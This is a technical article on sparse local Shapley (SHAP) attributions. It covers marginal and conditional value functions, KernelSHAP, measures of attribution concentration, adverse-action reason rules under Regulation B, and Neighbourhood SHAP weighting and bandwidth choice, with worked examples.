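# Sparse local Shapley attributions: when a few features account for a prediction, and how to test it

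## What a Shapley attribution of one prediction measures

A feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the input features, giving each feature a number. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and credit history and return a probability of default, and an attribution would assign part of that probability to each of the three. Shapley attributions use a rule from cooperative game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Most users know the machine-learning version as SHAP, the name Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

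Shapley attributions are often sparse, meaning that a few features receive nearly all the total absolute credit and the rest receive close to zero. People like sparse attributions because they are short enough to act on, and some variants of the method produce them more readily than others. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) reports sparser attributions when a prediction is compared with similar cases instead of the whole population. Whether a sparse attribution should be believed depends first on what its numbers measure, which depends on a choice the user may not know about.

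### Coalitions, the value function and the formula

In this section, f is the model, m is the number of features, and the instance x is the single input whose prediction needs explaining. The obvious way to learn what a feature contributed is to remove it and compute the prediction again. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing value, so the method substitutes a value from another source.

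A coalition S is the set of features that keep the instance's values while the others count as absent. The reference distribution, usually called "background data" in software manuals, is the population that supplies values for the absent features. The value function v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and draws from the reference distribution fill in the others. It equals f(x) when S contains every feature and the average prediction over the reference distribution when S is empty.

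Adding feature j to a coalition S changes the value by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), and the size of the change usually depends on which features are already there. If a model approves only applicants with a high income and low debts, adding the income matters more once the low debts are in. Shapley's rule lets the features enter one at a time in a random order and credits each with its average change over all m! orders:

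φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes feature j. The weight of S is the fraction of the m! feature orders in which the members of S come before j and the remaining features come after it. There are |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! such orders. The coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/m. With three features, for example, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both other features has weight 1/3.

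### The four axioms

Four properties, usually called axioms, recommend this rule over others.

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average reference prediction.
- Dummy: a feature whose arrival never changes v receives zero.
- Symmetry: two features that change v by the same amount, whichever coalition they join, receive equal credit.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

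By efficiency, the credits sum to the difference between this prediction and the average reference prediction. If the two are equal, the credits must sum to zero, however strongly the model depends on its inputs. Linearity is useful in practice because, as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out, the values for a linear ensemble of models follow from the values for its members.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves for any finite set of players. Papers and product pages often cite this uniqueness, but it holds only for a given v, and the theorem doesn't specify how to build v from a model. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several constructions from the literature, find that they give very different results, and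 conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification. That seems a little strong, since the axioms still determine the division once v is chosen. But Sundararajan and Najmi are right that the results differ because v is constructed differently.

### Two meanings of "absent"

The main choice is whether the values filled in for the absent features depend on the kept ones. Marginal Shapley values draw the absent features from the reference distribution regardless of the kept features. Conditional Shapley values draw them given the kept features, so if a height of 195 cm is kept, the weights filled in are those of tall people. (The two are also called "interventional" and "observational", respectively.) Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but, because it is hard to compute, approximated it by assuming independent features, which yields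 the marginal average. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

A small example shows how much they can differ. The probabilities come from *Explanation Models*, a set of slides on the Neighbourhood SHAP work; the rule and the arithmetic are added here. A hiring algorithm uses two yes-or-no features, strong and male. Half the applicants are strong and half are male. Men make up 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others. The algorithm hires exactly the strong applicants, so f = strong, and sex plays no part in the rule. For a strong man, f(x) = 1. The average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

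| Features kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| strong | 1 | 1 |
| male | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| strong and male | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in the third row, where the coalition includes "male" but not strength. The marginal version draws strength from all applicants and gets 0.5. The conditional version draws it from male applicants, of whom 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 80% are strong.

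The two features can enter in two orders, each with weight one half. Under the marginal version, strong raises the value from 0.5 to 1 in either order, so it receives 0.50. Male adds nothing in either order and receives 0. Under the conditional version, strong adds 0.5 if it comes first but only 0.2 if male has already raised the value to 0.8, so it receives the average, 0.35. Male adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it receives 0.15.

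The same model and instance can give a sparse attribution (0.50 and 0) or a spread-out one (0.35 and 0.15), and both satisfy every axiom. In the second, male gets credit because being male is evidence of strength in this population, even though the algorithm doesn't use sex. The effect grows with the correlation. If all strong applicants and no others were male, the conditional values would be 0.25 each. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this case to make the same point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

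Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores without violating the dummy axiom, as Janzing and colleagues explain. The axiom applies to v, and the conditional v changes when "male" is added, even though f does not. With marginal values, a feature that f never uses always receives zero.

Conditional Shapley values also credit unused features in models trained on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, it received no marginal credit but did receive conditional credit, and the other features received relatively less. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a sparse linear model to data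 on 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but conditional values gave non-zero credit to the other seven too. This is a serious drawback for a reader who wants to know how many features a model relies on.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate, because estimating them requires the distribution of the absent features given the kept ones for every coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi describe how averaging over the training rows that match the instance on the kept features can give every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. This happens when each of the instance's values is unique in the data, as is common with continuous measurements. Keeping any one feature then leaves only the instance itself as a match, so whichever feature enters first gets all the credit, and each feature enters first equally often. Smoothing (counting near matches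 as matches) helps, but they found that the attributions then change with the amount of smoothing.

Marginal values also have a drawback, because filling in features without regard to the kept ones can produce an off-manifold input, a combination unlike anything in the data, such as a height of 195 cm with the weight of a small child. The average still includes the model's output for such inputs, though nobody trained or tested the model on them.

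Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of version depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or true to the data. They offer an experiment for each side. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. I would not rely much on this result, because the model was a logistic regression. For a linear score, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test measures.

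In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues used real expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. The fitted model had kept only some genes from correlated groups, and conditional values assigned credit to the dropped ones as well. Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal values outright, on causal grounds.

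### An average of comparisons with single cases

Marginal values are easier to check when x is compared with one reference case at a time. For a reference case r, every absent feature takes r's value, and the resulting Shapley values add up to f(x) − f(r). Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that the marginal Shapley value is the average of these single-reference values over the reference distribution, which follows from linearity. In the hiring example, a comparison with any strong applicant gives 0 to both features, and a comparison with any other applicant gives 1 to strong and 0 to male. Half the applicants are strong, so the averages are 0.50 for strong and 0 for male. Conditional values do not decompose this way, because the cases used to fill in absent features change with the coalition.

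The decomposition shows that an attribution can be sparse even when the model is not. Merrick and Taly consider a moving company whose model hires only men who lift well. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are neither male nor good lifters. Suppose we explain the prediction for a man who lifts well. When he is compared with a man who does not, lifting gets all the credit for the difference in prediction. When he is compared with someone who is neither male nor a good lifter, each feature gets half. Averaged over all applicants, lifting gets 0.45 (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) and being male gets 0.05. Lifting gets 90% of the credit, although the model requires both features equally, because most of the people he is compared with are also men.

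Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in the average. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 rentals from a five-feature model of hourly bike rentals. The mean attribution was 47 for temperature and only 3 for the hour of the day, yet the hour had the largest absolute attribution of all five features in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons. Its contributions were positive against some reference cases and negative against others. Merrick and Taly advise looking at the spread of the single-reference values before trusting the mean.

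The choice of reference cases can also change how many features are on the list. A lending model gave a rejected applicant a default score of 0.28. Using all applications as the reference, Merrick and Taly found attributions of 0.10 for the number of recently opened accounts, 0.03 for the address feature, and 0.00 for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. When they used only accepted applications, the last three rose to between 0.02 and 0.03. Both sets of attributions are correct, because they compare the applicant with different groups. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the background distribution as part of the definition of a Shapley value. Neighbourhood Shapley values deliberately give more weight to reference cases near the instance.

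### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs v for all 2^m coalitions, which for twenty features is over a million, and each v is itself an average over reference cases. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, gets around this by regression. It fits an additive approximation g(S) = φ0 + Σ φ(j), where the sum runs over the features in S, to the values v(S). Each coalition other than the empty and the full one has the weight

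(m − 1) / [ C(m, |S|) × |S| × (m − |S|) ]

where C(m, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces g to match v exactly at both ends and so enforces efficiency. With these weights the least-squares coefficients are the Shapley values, a result that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. Very small and very large coalitions count most: with ten features, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014.

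The conditional hiring example can be fitted by hand. The intercept must be 0.5 and the two coefficients must sum to 0.5. Matching v for strong alone would require a coefficient of 0.5 on strong, and matching v for male alone would require 0.3 on male. These sum to 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. The two coalitions have equal weight, so least squares subtracts 0.15 from each coefficient, giving 0.35 for strong and 0.15 for male, as before.

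In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weights and solves the regression on that sample. The regression works with whichever value function the user supplies. Merrick and Taly describe KernelSHAP's usual reference draws as marginal, while *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, uses the same regression with conditional values. Covert and Lee (*Improving KernelSHAP*, 2020) show that the sampled estimates converge to the exact values as the number of coalitions grows. They could not prove the estimates unbiased at a finite sample size, but over 250 repeated runs on a census-income prediction, nearly all the error was random variation rather than bias. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out, reduced that variation considerably for the same number of model evaluations.

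## Deciding what counts as a sparse explanation, and measuring it

KernelSHAP gives each feature a number, its credit for the prediction. Suppose a model has eight features with credits of 0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Most people would say that two features account for the prediction. That claim can mean at least four different things, and the credits support only some of them.

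### What "a few features account for this" can mean

- Few non-zero credits: all but a few features receive exactly zero.
- Concentrated credit: a few features receive most of the total absolute credit, though the others may receive a little.
- A small sufficient set: holding a few features at the instance's values keeps the prediction, whatever values the others take. (A weaker version requires this only with a stated probability.)
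- Local dependence on few inputs: near the instance, the model's output changes with only a few features.

The list alone shows how many credits are non-zero and how concentrated they are. Sufficiency and local dependence are properties of the model, so establishing them requires further evaluations of it. The eight-feature list has concentrated credit, which is the usual meaning of a sparse attribution, but none of its credits are zero.

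An attribution can give non-zero credit to only one feature even when that feature is not sufficient for the prediction. If we compare the moving company's successful applicant only with men who do not lift well, lifting gets all the credit and being male gets exactly zero. But lifting well is not sufficient, because the model would reject a woman who lifts just as well.

A model can be sensitive to a feature that gets zero credit. Suppose a score equals x1 + 10 × x2, the reference averages are 0 and 0.5, and the instance is (1, 0.5). The marginal credits (coefficient times difference from the average) are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, whose value equals its average. But raising x2 by 0.1 would add 1 to the score, as much as the credit of x1.

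Conversely, a model can depend on only one input near an instance while its Shapley credits are spread across several. Suppose the model is max(x1, x2, x3) with inputs between 0 and 1, and the instance (1, 0.9, 0.8) is compared with a baseline of zeros. Near this instance the output equals x1, because x1 remains the largest input under small changes. But any of the three features can produce the first 0.8 of the output, so the credit for that part is split equally among them. Credit for the next 0.1 is split between x1 and x2, and credit for the last 0.1 goes to x1 alone. The resulting credits are about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27.

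"Sparse" can also describe a whole model. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe the number of active features, or L0 norm, as a complexity measure that training methods can limit directly. A model with three active features can have at most three non-zero marginal credits. Conditional credits have no such limit, as Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example showed. A model with hundreds of active features may still depend on very few of them around one instance.

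### Measures of concentration

Most measures start by turning the credits into shares. The share of feature j, written p(j) below, is its absolute credit divided by the sum of all the absolute credits. In the eight-feature list the credits are positive and add up to 1, so they are already shares.

| Measure | Calculation | Value for the eight-feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Count above a threshold | number of shares larger than t | 8 for t = 0; 4 for t = 0.04; 2 for t = 0.10 |
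| Top-k share | sum of the k largest shares | 80% for k = 2; 90% for k = 4 |
| Gini index | 1 − 2 Σ p(r) × (m − r + 0.5) / m, with the m shares ranked from smallest (r = 1) to largest (r = m) | 0.61 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(j) ln p(j) | 1.37 |
| Effective number of features | 1 / Σ p(j)² | 2.9 |

The count is the easiest measure to explain, but it depends almost entirely on the threshold. A threshold of zero is rarely useful with sampled estimates, because sampling error alone can make a true zero slightly positive or negative. In *Beyond Additivity*, Jialai She (2025) objects to the common practice of computing all the values and then discarding the small ones, because it takes a lot of computation when there are many features and may not select features faithfully. The paper's method instead limits the number of non-zero values during estimation, though the user still has to choose the limit.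 The method concerns a model's overall performance, not single predictions.

The top-k share is closest to what people usually mean by sparsity, but it doesn't show how the credit is divided among those k features. For example, one list might have one share of 0.75 and five of 0.05, while another has two shares of 0.40 and six of about 0.033. The top-two share is 80% in both, but the effective number of features is 1.7 in the first and 3.1 in the second. A reader of the first list would reasonably say that one feature dominates.

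The Gini index, borrowed from the study of income inequality, is zero when all shares are equal and rises towards 1 as they become more unequal. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) apply it to absolute attributions in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. Its weakness is that it rises when features with no credit are added. Adding 92 such features to the eight-feature list raises the index from 0.61 to 0.97, although the same features still account for the prediction. Even when eight features share the credit equally and the other 92 have none, the index is 0.92.

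Chalasani and colleagues point out that most of an image of a handwritten digit is black, and that their mushroom data has 22 categorical features, which become 120 yes-or-no columns, most of them zero for any one mushroom. An ordinarily trained model can therefore have a high index on both datasets, so they compare training methods by how far each one raises the index above that model's on the same data.

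They found that adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to increase its errors, made attributions sparser. On the digit images, it raised the average Gini index of DeepSHAP, an approximate Shapley method for neural networks, by 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 0.8%. A penalty on the size of the weights raised the index by only 0.007. The sparsity of an attribution therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and comparing two models' Gini indices can be informative when one index alone is not.

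An attribution can score high on sparsity and still be wrong. *GANMEX* (2020) compares methods for producing saliency maps, which are attributions over the pixels of an image. One of these methods, integrated gradients, multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline by the model's average gradient for that pixel along the straight line from the baseline to the image. With a baseline of zeros, its maps were about as sparse as those of the other leading methods, but the paper attributes this to the maps wrongly leaving out key features. Such omissions happen easily because a pixel equal to the baseline gets zero credit, however much it matters to the classification.

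Entropy avoids the Gini index's problem with empty features, because a share of zero adds nothing to it. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) use it to measure an explanation's complexity in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. Entropy is zero when one feature has all the credit and ln m when m features share it equally, so the maximum for eight features is 2.08. They keep complexity separate from faithfulness. An attribution that divides the credit equally over every feature is complex, but it may describe the model accurately.

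An entropy of 1.37 is easier to interpret as its exponential, 3.9, which is the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. The effective number of features is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and it also equals k when k features share the credit equally. For the eight-feature list, the sum of squares is 0.348, which gives 2.9.

The effective number is smaller than the exponential of the entropy because squaring makes small shares almost disappear. This can mislead when many features have small shares. Suppose one feature has half the credit and 500 others have 0.1% each. The effective number is 4.0, although no four features carry much more than half the credit. The exponential of the entropy is about 45. Neither matches the number of features a reader would want listed, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy, though convenient to compute,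 may not match how people think of complexity.

For most purposes, it is enough to report a top-k share and the effective number, along with the total absolute credit. The total matters because shares always add up to 100%, even when there is almost no credit to divide.

### Concentrated credit and sufficient sets

None of these measures establishes sufficiency. For max(x1, x2, x3) at the instance (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, whichever feature enters first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other two add nothing. Each feature enters first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. The Gini index is 0 and the effective number is 3, the least sparse values possible for three features. Yet any one feature suffices, because holding it at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever values between 0 and 1 the other two take.

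She credits Fryer and colleagues (2021) with a winner-takes-all payoff of this kind and treats it as a case where contributions do not add up. The proposed remedy is to learn an increasing transformation of the coalition values that makes the contributions add up. But this cannot determine which of three identical features to name, so with a limit of one feature, the choice among them would be arbitrary.

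A decision threshold is enough to cause the opposite failure. Suppose the eight credits are the amounts that eight features add to a score with a baseline of zero, and no feature can contribute less than zero. The instance scores 1.00, and the rule approves any score of at least 0.90. The top two features have 80% of the credit, but if the other six contribute nothing, the score falls to 0.80 and the approval is lost. Adding the third feature raises the score only to 0.85, so approval requires the top four, which bring it to exactly 0.90.

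The top two features would have been sufficient with a cutoff of 0.75, and the top one with a cutoff of 0.45. The attribution is the same in all three cases because it explains the score, which does not depend on the cutoff.

One could explain the yes-or-no decision instead of the score. With the cutoff at 0.9, the two largest features receive about 0.37 each, so their joint share falls to 74%, and the other six features share the rest. The two largest receive equal credit, although one adds 0.50 to the score and the other 0.30, because no coalition can reach 0.9 without both. Anyone reporting a sparse attribution should therefore state which output it explains, since a score and the decision based on it can give different rankings and shares.

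Nguyen and Martínez (2020) proposed a measure closer to sufficiency, "effective complexity", which *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes as the smallest number of important features needed to keep the expected loss within a tolerance. If we count a changed decision as the loss and allow none, the threshold example has an effective complexity of four. The max example has an effective complexity of one if we count any change in the output as the loss. Computing the measure requires the model as well as the list, and a choice of values for the features not kept. Proving that a set is sufficient for every possible value of the other features is even more demanding.

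### Opposite signs and overlapping columns

The shares use absolute values so that positive and negative credits do not cancel in the total, but this can also mislead. Suppose three features receive 0.50, −0.45 and 0.05, so that the prediction is 0.10 above the reference average. The top two have 95% of the absolute credit, but together they raise the prediction by only 0.05, the same as the third feature alone. It would therefore be wrong to tell a user that the top two explain 95% of the difference from the average.

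The simplest remedy is to list the positive and negative credits separately, along with their net difference. Dividing the signed credits by their sum does not help, since it gives shares of 500%, −450% and 50%.

An attribution can also look sparse because credits cancel when averaged over reference cases, as they did for the hour of the day in Merrick and Taly's bike-rental model. For example, if comparisons with two reference cases give two features credits of (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), the average is (0, 0.5). Only the second feature then appears to matter, although both mattered in each comparison.

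Averaging can also hide sparsity. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two attributions, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each with zero entropy. Their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues were combining different explanation methods, but the arithmetic is the same for an average over reference cases.

Every measure also depends on how the data divides information into columns. Suppose the feature with a credit of 0.50 is an applicant's debt, and the data contains five identical copies of the debt column. If a model uses only one copy, that copy still has a marginal credit of 0.50. A model that spreads the same weight evenly over all five makes identical predictions on real applicants, but each copy now has a credit of 0.10. The effective number rises from 2.9 to 6.8, the top-two share falls from 80% to 40%, and debt no longer ranks first.

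Conditional credits would be the same for both models. If debt and the other features are mutually independent, each copy of debt gets 0.10 whichever copies the model uses, because keeping any one copy reveals the rest. So conditional credits make the explanation look spread out in both cases, while marginal credits depend on which copies the model uses, which is arbitrary. Real columns are seldom exact copies, but several measures of debt or of payment history can come close.

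Grouping such columns usually gives a more useful count. In an additive model with marginal values, the group's credit is the sum of its members' credits, but this no longer holds when features interact. If x2 and x3 in the max example enter as one player, the group and x1 get 1/2 each, whereas summing the individual credits would give the group 2/3 and x1 only 1/3. The analyst should therefore recompute the values with the groups as players. The analyst should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because merging enough columns can make almost any attribution look sparse.

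### How many reasons to report

In practice, the number of features to show someone often comes from a convention about what readers find helpful, because a measure of concentration does not determine it. For example, in the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for denying credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number but describes more than four reasons as "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

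The same commentary forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any principal reason, so four reasons are not always enough, although the guidance is sometimes read that way. A lender whose model produced five equally large reasons would have trouble defending a list of four. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does set a limit for a different disclosure, the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. The maximum is four, or five if the number of credit inquiries is among them. Listing these factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision.

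Four reasons can cover very different shares of the total credit. They would cover 90% in the eight-feature list but 20% if twenty features had equal credits, and the applicant would receive a notice of the same length in both cases. A short list also doesn't mean that correcting the four factors would lead to an approval, which would be a claim about sufficiency.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The commentary allows other methods if they give substantially similar results. When the total score is a sum of points for separate factors, each shortfall is that factor's marginal Shapley credit with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in the reference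 distribution.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 10 for length of residence. If the averages for all applicants are 35 and 20, the applicant falls short by 15 and 10, so payment history comes first. If the averages for applicants near the passing mark are 25 and 20, the shortfalls are 5 and 10, so length of residence comes first. The regulator accepts both methods, so a lender can comply with either list.

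The guidance on four reasons is still in force in 2026. On 22 April the bureau published a final rule amending the regulation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect 90 days later. The rule covers disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special purpose credit programs, and does not change the commentary on notices of denial. According to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew two circulars about such notices on 12 May 2025, one on decisions based on complex algorithms and the other on the use of sample forms. The duty to give reasons remains, but lenders have lost some explanation of how it applies to machine-learning models.

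Colorado's amended AI law, by contrast, will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that customers will also get a way to correct inaccuracies. A complete list is better for finding errors, because a short list may omit the feature that contains the wrong entry, but it does not show the customer which entries mattered most.

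## Computing Shapley values against a neighbourhood

A lender that compares an applicant only with people near the passing mark chooses the reference group by hand. Neighbourhood SHAP, by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, automatically builds one for each instance by giving more weight to reference cases that resemble it. The credits then add up to the difference between the instance's prediction and the average prediction for similar cases.

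One of the paper's examples shows why someone might want neighbourhood values. The model returns 2 × x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise, and the features are independent with standard normal distributions. Two instances both have x2 = 2, but x1 is 0.1 in the first and 2 in the second. The prediction is 8 for both, and ordinary marginal Shapley values give each feature 3.75 in both cases. With a bandwidth of 1, the neighbourhood values are 4.2 for x1 and 2.5 for x2 at the first instance, but 0.1 and 3.7 at the second. Few cases similar to the second instance have a negative x1, so x1 accounts for almost none of the difference between its prediction and theirs.

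*VARSHAP* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which changing a group of data far from the explained point turned one feature's SHAP credit from positive to negative. The paper calls this a flaw and proposes a method that perturbs features around the explained point and attributes the resulting variance. Whether sensitivity to distant data is a flaw depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know why the bank treats them differently from most people needs the distant cases in the comparison.

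### The procedure

Neighbourhood SHAP adds a set of weights to KernelSHAP:

1. Scale the features, so that none dominates the distance merely because of its units. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give each feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Choose a distance D. They use Euclidean distance for continuous features and count any mismatch in a categorical feature as 1.
3. Draw L reference cases. For each coalition S, run the model with the features in S at the instance's values and the others at each reference case's values.
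4. Give each reference case the weight w = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth.
5. For each coalition, compute v(S) as the weighted average of the model's outputs.
6. Fit the KernelSHAP regression to these values of v(S).

With σ = 1, reference cases at distances of 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.02. The scaling in the first two steps means that the neighbourhood restricts income more tightly than sex, because two random cases have an average squared difference of 2 on a standardised continuous feature but only 0.5 on an evenly split yes-or-no feature. An analyst who wants the opposite has to change the distance.

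The fifth step is an example of self-normalised importance sampling. The aim is to average over a neighbourhood distribution, whose density is proportional to the reference density multiplied by the weight. Drawing from it directly would require a model of that density. Importance sampling draws from the ordinary reference distribution instead and corrects with weights:

v(S) ≈ Σ w(i) f(x_S, r(i)) / Σ w(i)

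Here f(x_S, r(i)) is the model's output when the features in S come from the instance and the rest from reference case r(i). "Self-normalised" means that we divide by the sum of the weights, so we do not need to know the constant of proportionality.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that this formula is the same as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a 1964 method that predicts an outcome at a point by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases. The bandwidth has a different role in the two uses. Regression estimates the value at the point itself, so a wide bandwidth introduces error, and a larger sample allows a narrower one. In Neighbourhood SHAP, the bandwidth determines which cases the instance is compared with. More data will make the estimate for a given bandwidth more precise, but will not show which bandwidth is right.

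Ghalebikesabi and colleagues called the estimator unbiased in an earlier version of the paper. In the published version, they call it consistent, meaning that it converges to the right value as the number of references grows. The correction matters when there are few references. With a single reference, its weight cancels out of the fraction, and the expected result is the average over the whole population, however narrow the neighbourhood.

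Changing the bandwidth requires no new model evaluations, because the mixed inputs stay the same and only their weights change. With 11 features and 100 references, computing all 2,048 coalitions takes about 205,000 evaluations for any number of bandwidths. A method that draws new points around the instance for each bandwidth would need over ten million evaluations for 50 bandwidths.

### Weighting the absent features or the whole row

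The distance in step 4 could cover all the features or only the absent ones. The main-text formulas in the paper by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use only the absent features, so a reference row can have a different weight in each coalition. The supplement gives a KernelSHAP formula in which each row has one weight, based on all its features. It also describes the neighbourhood value as a weighted average of the single-reference values, which is correct only if each row keeps the same weight in every coalition.

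The two schemes can disagree, as the hiring example, in which only strength counts, shows. Strong men make up 40% of the applicants, women who are not strong another 40%, and the other two groups 10% each. The instance is again a strong man. Suppose each mismatch with him halves the weight of a reference case (a bandwidth of about 1.2).

| Features kept | v, weighting whole rows | v, weighting absent features |
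|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| strong | 1 | 1 |
| male | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| strong and male | 1 | 1 |

When no features are kept, both schemes weight applicants by both features. The weighted shares are 0.4 for strong men, 0.05 for strong women, 0.05 for men who are not strong, and 0.1 for women who are not strong. Strong applicants have 0.45 of the total of 0.6, which gives 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. When "male" is kept, whole-row weighting does not change these weights. The other scheme weights by strength alone, so strong applicants have a weighted share of 0.5 and the others 0.25, which gives 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

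Weighting by the whole row gives "strong" an attribution of 0.25 and "male" 0. Weighting by only the absent features gives "strong" 0.292 and "male" −0.042, although the algorithm does not use sex. Before "male" joins the coalition, the weights favour men, most of whom are strong in this population. Once "male" joins, sex no longer affects the weights, so v falls.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues argue that, unlike conditional values, neighbourhood values built from a marginal reference distribution keep the properties of marginal Shapley values when the bandwidth is small enough. In this example, that is true only of whole-row weighting. Under the other scheme, the unused feature gets more of the absolute credit as the neighbourhood narrows. Its share is 12.5% when a mismatch halves the weight, 24% when it quarters the weight, and close to 37.5% when the weight of a mismatch approaches zero.

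Still, one reason to weight only the absent features is that a mixed input differs from the instance only in those features. The distance over them is therefore the distance between the instance and the input that the model receives. Suppose the instance is a strong man, the reference case is a woman who is not strong, and "male" is kept. The mixed input is a man who is not strong, which is one mismatch away from the instance, but whole-row weighting counts two.

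The schemes agree when the features are independent and the distance is Euclidean, because the weight is then a product of one factor per feature. Otherwise, whole-row weighting is safer for counting the features a model uses. It is also easy to explain as an average of comparisons with similar cases. Existing software may need little change, since KernelSHAP can already use unequal weights. Hwang and colleagues note that its K-means option replaces the background rows with weighted clusters.

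### Choosing the bandwidth

Suppose the model predicts 10 for the instance, and 9, 8, 5 and 2 for four reference cases at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The total credit is 10 minus the weighted average of the reference predictions.

| Bandwidth | Weight on the nearest case | Effective sample size | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.8 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.9 | 2.36 |
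| 5 | 28% | 3.9 | 3.64 |
| infinite | 25% | 4.0 | 4.00 |

An infinite bandwidth gives every case the same weight and reproduces KernelSHAP. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that the values converge to zero as the bandwidth does, which is true for a continuous population because it always has cases arbitrarily close to the instance. In a finite sample, the weight moves to the nearest case, so the attribution becomes a comparison with one neighbour, and the total credit here approaches 1. The total credit reaches zero only if the sample contains the instance itself or an exact copy.

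The total changes with the bandwidth, so they recommend dividing the values by their standard deviation or by the sum of their absolute values before comparing bandwidths. This makes the pattern of credit comparable but hides how small the total has become.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted references that would give about the same precision. The usual formula is (Σ w)² / Σ w², which is also the formula for the effective number of features, with shares of weight in place of shares of credit. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues do not use the term, but their formula for the variance of v(S) multiplies each output's squared deviation from the weighted average by the square of that output's share of the weight. If the outputs vary equally at all distances, the variance of v(S) is the variance of the outputs divided by the effective sample size.

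A small effective sample can change the ranking of the features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a control experiment that ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a fixed model with different random background samples. With 50 background rows, 11% of feature pairs changed order in some runs because of sampling noise alone, compared with 4% with 200 rows. A neighbourhood calculation that starts with 2,000 references but has an effective size of 50 may produce similarly unstable rankings. Outputs usually vary less near the instance, which reduces the noise, but the credits are usually smaller too.

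The bike-rental results in the supplement show how much precision can be lost by using a neighbourhood. With 2,000 references and ten features, the ordinary Shapley value for the hour of the day had a standard error of about 128. The neighbourhood value, estimated from the same model evaluations, had a standard error that ranged from about 131 to about 582 depending on the bandwidth, so at worst it was over four times as large.

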